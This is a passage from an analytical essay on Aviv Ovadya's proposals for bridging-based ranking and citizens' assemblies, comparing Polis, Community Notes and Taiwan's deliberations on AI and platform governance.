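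In Gelauff's sample, 81.7% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, but the study can't separate the effect of this ordering from people's real opinions. Organisers also influence the outcome. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation.

These findings fit Ovadya and Thorburn's description of Polis as a system for allocating attention, and make it look more like a feed than is commonly thought. But they mean that the agreement Polis reports is partly a product of its design, so a platform would have to copy more than the scoring formula to get similar results.

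### Community Notes as a closer example

Community Notes is a better test of Ovadya's idea because it operates on a large social network. Users write notes about posts that may mislead, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software uses past ratings to estimate the quality of each note and the viewpoint of each rater. X shows a note to the public only if people with different viewpoints have found it helpful.

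Polis and Community Notes both infer differences of opinion from votes, without using information about which party people support. Polis then sorts people into separate groups, while Community Notes places them along a continuum, which avoids the forced split that Moats and Tseng criticised in the Uber data. Community Notes can also learn from ratings of many different posts, whereas each Polis conversation starts with no votes.

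Ovadya presents the two side by side and does not make Tang's claim that Polis inspired Community Notes.

His 2022 report cites Twitter's own surveys, in which most respondents, including people from across the political spectrum, found Birdwatch's approved notes at least somewhat helpful. It also cites a separate study, which found that ratings from enough users came fairly close to the judgements of professional fact-checkers. This suggests that approval across divides can identify useful notes, but neither result shows that the notes made people less hostile to each other.

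### From a consultation to a feed

Community Notes still has a lot in common with a consultation. Its raters are volunteers who all answer roughly the same question, whether a note helps. Polis also has willing participants and a set question. An ordinary feed has neither, which is the weakest point in the comparison.

A like on a feed can mean agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend, and people who dislike a post often scroll past it. Likes from opposing groups therefore don't always show that a post bridges a divide. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that their method might promote cat videos, which nearly everyone enjoys but which do nothing for political understanding. A moderator would remove them from a consultation about taxis because they are off-topic.

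A platform also has to decide which divides matter. Polis groups people by their votes on a single subject, so the groups at least reflect differences about that subject. Software that grouped people by everything they do online might find a divide such as Ovadya and Thorburn's example of librarians and people who like fishing, and bridging it would achieve little. People who post on a feed also have much more to gain from a high rank than people who write Polis statements. They could learn to produce "bridging-bait", or use fake accounts to imitate support from the other side.

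Ovadya claims that feeds and consultations can both reward approval across divides, not that they are the same. Ordinary recommendation systems fall outside his 2023 paper's definition of collective response systems because they try to give each user what that user wants instead of helping a group reach a decision.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on X, Facebook and Reddit, shows one way to adapt the idea to a feed. One of its ranking systems left non-political posts alone and replaced posts about political or social issues with others that an AI model judged valuable, interesting and engaging to both the average Republican and the average Democrat. This design avoids promoting uncontroversial posts such as cat videos, and it settles in advance which divide matters. But the system relied on a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like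 instead of their actual votes, and the researchers did not systematically validate the model's scores.

Bridging-based ranking therefore seems most promising for tasks that resemble a consultation, such as rating notes or ordering the comments under a post. Using it to rank a whole feed is more speculative, and Polis's record in Taiwan does little to support the idea.

### Clyde's objection and Ovadya's reply

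Even if the method worked on a feed, it might not be good for democracy. Austin Clyde, a computer scientist and then a visiting fellow at Harvard, argued this in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), a response to Ovadya's February post. Clyde agreed that engagement ranking and chronological feeds served democracy badly, but doubted that any metric could do better.

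Clyde compared bridging-based ranking with small groups of citizens who spend a few days discussing an issue with experts and a trained moderator. Those citizens form opinions they have thought through and can endorse. People scrolling through a feed get none of this, because an algorithm's ranking replaces their own judgement, and there may be no way to explain that ranking.

He was most worried about over-optimisation. A system that rewards broad approval might teach people to soften what they say, or might silence some views. Clyde asked whether climate campaigners should play down alarming news to win over sceptics, and argued that extreme positions are sometimes necessary for progress.

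In the May report, Ovadya concedes much of this, accepting that heavy-handed bridging could stifle democratic debate or hamper necessary activism, and calls for research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict. Ovadya also replies that no ranking is neutral. Engagement ranking and chronological feeds already favour some kinds of speech, so platforms can't avoid the problem by changing nothing. *Bridging Systems* adds that the aim is to improve conflict, not to end it, and that people can value a post from the other side without agreeing with it.

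The point about neutrality is a good answer to anyone who would keep engagement ranking, but it doesn't resolve the climate example, because an accurate post would still rank lower if one group disliked it. The Uber consultation shows why this is hard to fix. The milder statement about taxi service, which Uber's opponents accepted, was more useful for writing rules than the one about drivers' bad manners, but it left out a complaint that some passengers may have had good reason to make.

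Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge further limits. Changing what people pay attention to doesn't remove other sources of division, such as violence, economic inequality or historical injustice, and bridging one divide can make another worse. Measures of success can also conflict. In one experiment they cite, an intervention reduced hostility between partisans but increased support for partisan violence.

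Ovadya and Thorburn also warn that bridging may be too neutral a goal. If people on the left and right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, a post that expresses it could win approval from both. Polis's score would have the same problem unless the minority was large and distinct enough to form its own group. They suggest that such cases may need extra constraints on what the ranking can reward. In his May report, Ovadya would ideally leave such choices to citizens' assemblies.

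## Why Ovadya prefers citizens' assemblies for governing platforms and AI

Ovadya set out his case for citizens' assemblies in a Belfer Center paper in October 2021, about seven months after he interviewed Tang. A lottery picks the members of a citizens' assembly so that together they resemble the population. They are paid to learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Despite Ovadya's interest in Polis, his argument there doesn't mention Taiwan. He relies on Ireland, which used an assembly to break a deadlock over abortion; France, which held one on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests; and South Korea, which used a similar process to decide on nuclear power.

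Ovadya proposes that online platforms hand hard policy questions to democratic processes, chiefly assemblies, an approach he calls platform democracy. Chief executives or governments now settle these questions, and he thinks that often neither is rewarded for serving the public. Facebook had already tried letting users vote on its rules, but the referendums failed because hardly anyone took part.

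### An assembly on Facebook's political advertising

Ovadya illustrates the proposal with an imagined assembly on political advertising in the United States:

1. Mark Zuckerberg gives a fixed sum to an independent organisation that runs assemblies, along with a set question: what kinds of political ads should Facebook allow, and how narrowly may advertisers target them?
2. He makes a commitment in advance. Facebook will adopt any recommendation that wins, say, more than 70% of the assembly's vote, or will explain in detail why it rejects any that wins more than 50%, or both.
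3. The organisation invites politicians, campaign groups, academics and Facebook's own managers to argue for the policies they want.
4. American users, and possibly other people whom the ads affect, can sign up to a pool. A lottery then picks about 100 of them to form a representative group.
5. Members spend one to three weekends learning about the subject and at least one more deliberating in small groups with trained facilitators. They can call more experts and rewrite proposals, and they finish by voting on each one.
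6. Facebook adopts the proposals or responds to them, as it promised.

Ovadya thought all this could take less than three months.

The second step is the largest departure from vTaiwan, whose own supporters complained that officials could ignore its results. A public promise made before anyone knows the outcome is harder to back out of. But the proposal doesn't force a company to make that promise, and Ovadya relies on executives' reluctance to take responsibility for divisive decisions.

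The 70% threshold also protects against an unlucky draw. Suppose the public would split evenly on a proposal after the same learning process. In a purely random group of 100, more than 70 people would almost never vote for it, but 55 or more would do so nearly one time in five. A narrow majority in an assembly this small is therefore weak evidence of what the wider public would decide.

Facebook already had an Oversight Board of experts, which rules on disputed posts. Ovadya thought the board suited individual cases, but that policies needed the stronger mandate of a group drawn from the people they affect. The board could help by choosing which questions to send to an assembly.

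### What Polis leaves out

Ovadya gives tools like Polis a supporting role for two reasons, one about how much participants learn and the other about who takes part.

The first comes from his 2023 paper on collective response systems, which he defines by three processes. In responding, everyone in a group can answer a prompt in their own words. In evaluating, each person judges some of the other answers. In distilling, the software combines those judgements to find the answers that best represent the group, and shows them to the participants. In Ovadya's example, a city asks 5,000 residents about the biggest challenge facing its schools. Remesh could run the exercise live in five minutes, while Polis might take days or weeks. A thousand people speaking one at a time in a town hall could also take days, and a million would take decades.

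But Ovadya warns that a single round yields "gut opinions, not considered judgments". Participants have no briefing, no experts to question, no paid time and no moderator to help them work through a disagreement. He considers these resources crucial for important decisions.

This criticism is fair to a Polis survey on its own, but less fair to vTaiwan, which added fact-finding and a facilitated meeting. Even so, most people who had voted on Uber could at best watch the meeting, and they didn't vote again after hearing the arguments.

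His second reason concerns attention, which *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) treats as a scarce resource that every kind of democracy has to ration. Elections require a little attention from each voter and leave the rest to representatives. Referendums require a little from everyone on each question. Open consultations take a moderate amount from whoever is interested, and assemblies take a great deal from a few people chosen by lottery.

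The people interested enough to join an open consultation may include businesses that stand to profit, people with extreme views and marginalised groups. Ovadya thinks their contributions can be invaluable, but most of the public doesn't take part. Polis's group-informed consensus doesn't solve this, because it can only balance the groups that participate.

He suggests three remedies:

- **Repeated rounds.** Once residents have picked the biggest challenge facing their schools, a second round can ask them how to solve it. Ovadya calls this a collective dialogue. It allows more thought but doesn't change who takes part.
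- **The same tools with a lottery-chosen group.** Ovadya compares this to a lightweight citizens' assembly. It deals with self-selection, but participants may still know little about the issue.
- **Public input into an assembly.** Anyone can contribute through Polis, and the assembly considers the results alongside expert evidence before deciding.

The third remedy goes furthest because it keeps participation open while giving the decision to people who have had time to study the question. Polis's developers also see Polis and citizens' assemblies as compatible. Barry's guide from the Computational Democracy Project, *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, describes six ways to combine them.

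Ovadya also mentions places where enough signatures on a petition can put an issue before an assembly. Join already has petitions with a signature threshold, but when one reaches it, officials write the response themselves.

Ovadya would still use collective response systems such as Polis far more often than assemblies, either on their own for less important decisions or for parts of a larger process.

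### From platforms to AI

In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Ovadya (2023) extends the argument from social media to AI. He fears that a few companies or authoritarian states might control extremely powerful systems, or that everyone might have access to them without any safeguards. He wants democratic processes that can work quickly enough, and across enough countries, to avoid both outcomes.

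Citizens' assemblies could decide what values an AI system follows by default, a choice that companies mostly make themselves. OpenAI or Google, for example, could convene an assembly every quarter to update the principles for its models. AI could translate between members, summarise evidence and take over some of the facilitators' work. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* presents Polis and Remesh as further aids that can find points of consensus and complement fuller deliberation.

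The essay doesn't mention Taiwan. It cites Tang only on sortition, not Polis, through a Fortune article co-authored with Hélène Landemore and Andrew Sorota, *Why Picking Citizens at Random Could Be the Best Way to Govern AI*, which appears in the references.

By then Ovadya had some experience of trying to persuade companies. He had worked with Twitter on a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. Meta had gone further, with a deliberation across 32 countries in 19 languages, though Ovadya thought it far from perfect. OpenAI had also launched a grant programme for ten projects on democratic ways to govern AI, and Ovadya discloses that he was an adviser. The essay doesn't name the ten projects, so it's unclear from the essay whether a vTaiwan team received a grant, and his advisory role isn't evidence that he shaped any particular project.

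Companies can call almost any consultation democratic, so *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale for how much power an organisation has actually given up. Ovadya and his colleagues presented the paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
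| L1 | Advises the organisation when it asks |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

Polis appears in an appendix to the paper, though Taiwan is not among the paper's examples. Anthropic used Polis to collect principles for an AI model from a roughly representative group of Americans, which is close to Ovadya's second remedy. The company then edited the principles, trained a research model on them and later used one of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate this as L1 because Anthropic had not said beforehand how it would decide what to accept.

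vTaiwan would also be at L1. Join is harder to place, because a petition with enough signatures triggers a response automatically, as at L4, but officials can still refuse the request. The scale assumes that a process becomes binding before it becomes automatic, and Taiwan did these things in the other order.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding vote by poorly informed or unrepresentative participants commits everyone to a bad decision. The paper's recommendation for how much power to transfer therefore depends on the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the result and the public's trust.

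Ovadya's current organisation, the AI & Democracy Foundation, has kept the same emphasis. It describes its focus on its website as "representative deliberations (such as citizen assemblies)" and doesn't mention Taiwan there. Its team includes his co-authors Konya and Thorburn. The foundation and DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes sortition, convene a network on technology for deliberation. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), the network's co-lead, Claudia Chwalisz, and McKinney and colleagues ask how such technology can strengthen people's ability to deliberate.

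Others in this field do use Taiwan as an example. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Chwalisz, Sifry and colleagues, 2025), a series of essays on AI and assemblies to which Tang contributed, includes Taiwan among its case studies.

### Taiwan's own assemblies on AI

Taiwan itself has moved towards sortition, though it began with something closer to vTaiwan. In May 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies*, the ministry joined the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies" to involve the public in deciding how AI should develop. Tang, in *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, describes a Polis conversation that July, which set the agenda for face-to-face workshops in August and September. The ministry invited "relevant stakeholders" to the workshops. Although the project was called "assemblies", neither account mentions choosing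 anyone by lottery.

The partners included OpenAI, Anthropic and Harvard's GETTING-Plurality network. Ovadya belonged to the network, but that doesn't show that he helped design the events.

For the online assembly of 23 March 2024, by contrast, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. Organisers selected people from those who replied to match the population by gender, age and place of residence, and recruited some digital professionals directly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* gives attendance as both 447 and 436. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* gives 447.

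Participants received a briefing booklet and met in online groups of about ten, where software managed speaking time. Each group sent questions to a panel of eight experts. Everyone completed the same survey before and after, so the ministry could see how opinions had changed.

The largest change was on whether platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support fell by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6%, while most other answers changed much less. The drop supports Ovadya's distinction between gut opinions and considered ones, since a survey without deliberation would have shown overwhelming support for a rule that many participants then reconsidered.

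The results were less helpful on the main question of whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them. About 85% said platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86% said the government should, so officials could claim support for either approach.

This was a light process by Ovadya's standards. It lasted an afternoon, while the assemblies he describes often take 40 hours or more. It was also a deliberative poll, in which people judge options that organisers prepared, whereas members of a citizens' assembly usually write their own recommendations.

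Its effect on the law is uncertain. Chen and Wang, in *Using AI to Strengthen Democracy*, write that the participants' consensus informed Articles 30 to 32 of the cabinet's draft anti-fraud act, but they date the event to early 2023, a year too early. The ministry's report says only that the findings were in line with the draft, which banned fraudulent content in online advertising and required advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people.

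The timing is consistent with some influence. The ministry discussed the findings with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April, and the cabinet approved the anti-fraud package on 9 May, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The act took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024).

The deepfake rule is the closest match, since about 90% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated material. In a later talk, Tang also recalled participants saying that advertisements impersonating celebrities had to be removed. The connection to the rest of the three articles is less clear. The Ministry of Digital Affairs later fined Meta NT$50,000 for each of two advertisements under Article 31, because Facebook had not properly disclosed who commissioned and sponsored them.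 None of the survey results in the ministry's report concerns such disclosure.

There is no evidence that Ovadya inspired Taiwan's use of a lottery, which predates his work on the subject. The university that ran the 2024 event had already worked with Stanford on national online deliberations in 2021 and 2022.

### The case for open consultation

Open consultation still has advantages over a lottery-chosen group. Polis is fast, far cheaper and open to anyone with an internet connection. Its low cost also makes it easier to consult people again when circumstances change.

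It is also good at finding people with direct knowledge. A random group of 100 Taiwanese might have included no taxi drivers in 2015, while the Uber consultation invited both taxi and Uber drivers. Ovadya would have such people testify to an assembly, whose members would weigh their claims. But some of vTaiwan's most useful results were concessions, such as Uber's promise to hand over its insurance policy. An assembly can recommend a concession, but only the company or ministry concerned can make it.

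Assemblies may also represent the public less well than their supporters suggest. Tang called the 2024 participants "statistically the same as the wider polity". This was roughly true of gender, age and region, but 88% had at least a college education. The organisers had planned for about half to need a computer or the internet at work, but 93% did. Sortition determines whom organisers invite and select, but people still decide whether to reply, and this event asked them to spend an afternoon online discussing AI. The Facebook proposal has the same weakness, because its lottery draws only from people who have signed up.

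Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their assessment of an imagined British assembly on AI persuasion. Its 100 members match the population on five characteristics, including education and home ownership, and deliberate for 60 hours. But many smaller groups have no member, people who usually avoid politics are harder to recruit, and the organisers set the initial agenda. Ovadya recommends pay, childcare and help with internet access, which can reduce these problems. These measures would probably have improved the Taiwanese sample too, but they would have raised the cost, and online consultation is attractive because it is cheap.

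A more basic objection is that even a perfectly representative assembly leaves out nearly everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and calls for more attention to how AI might reshape the wider publics democracy depends on. Ovadya partly answers this objection by proposing to broadcast hearings and collect comments, so that other people can follow the members' reasoning. That may help the public accept a decision, but it doesn't give them the same chance as the members to learn and change their minds.

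Governments and companies would also need staff who can run these processes and act on the results. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Ovadya's foundation works on this problem, which he identified as early as 2023, when he warned that AI was advancing far faster than the organisations trying to build better democratic processes.
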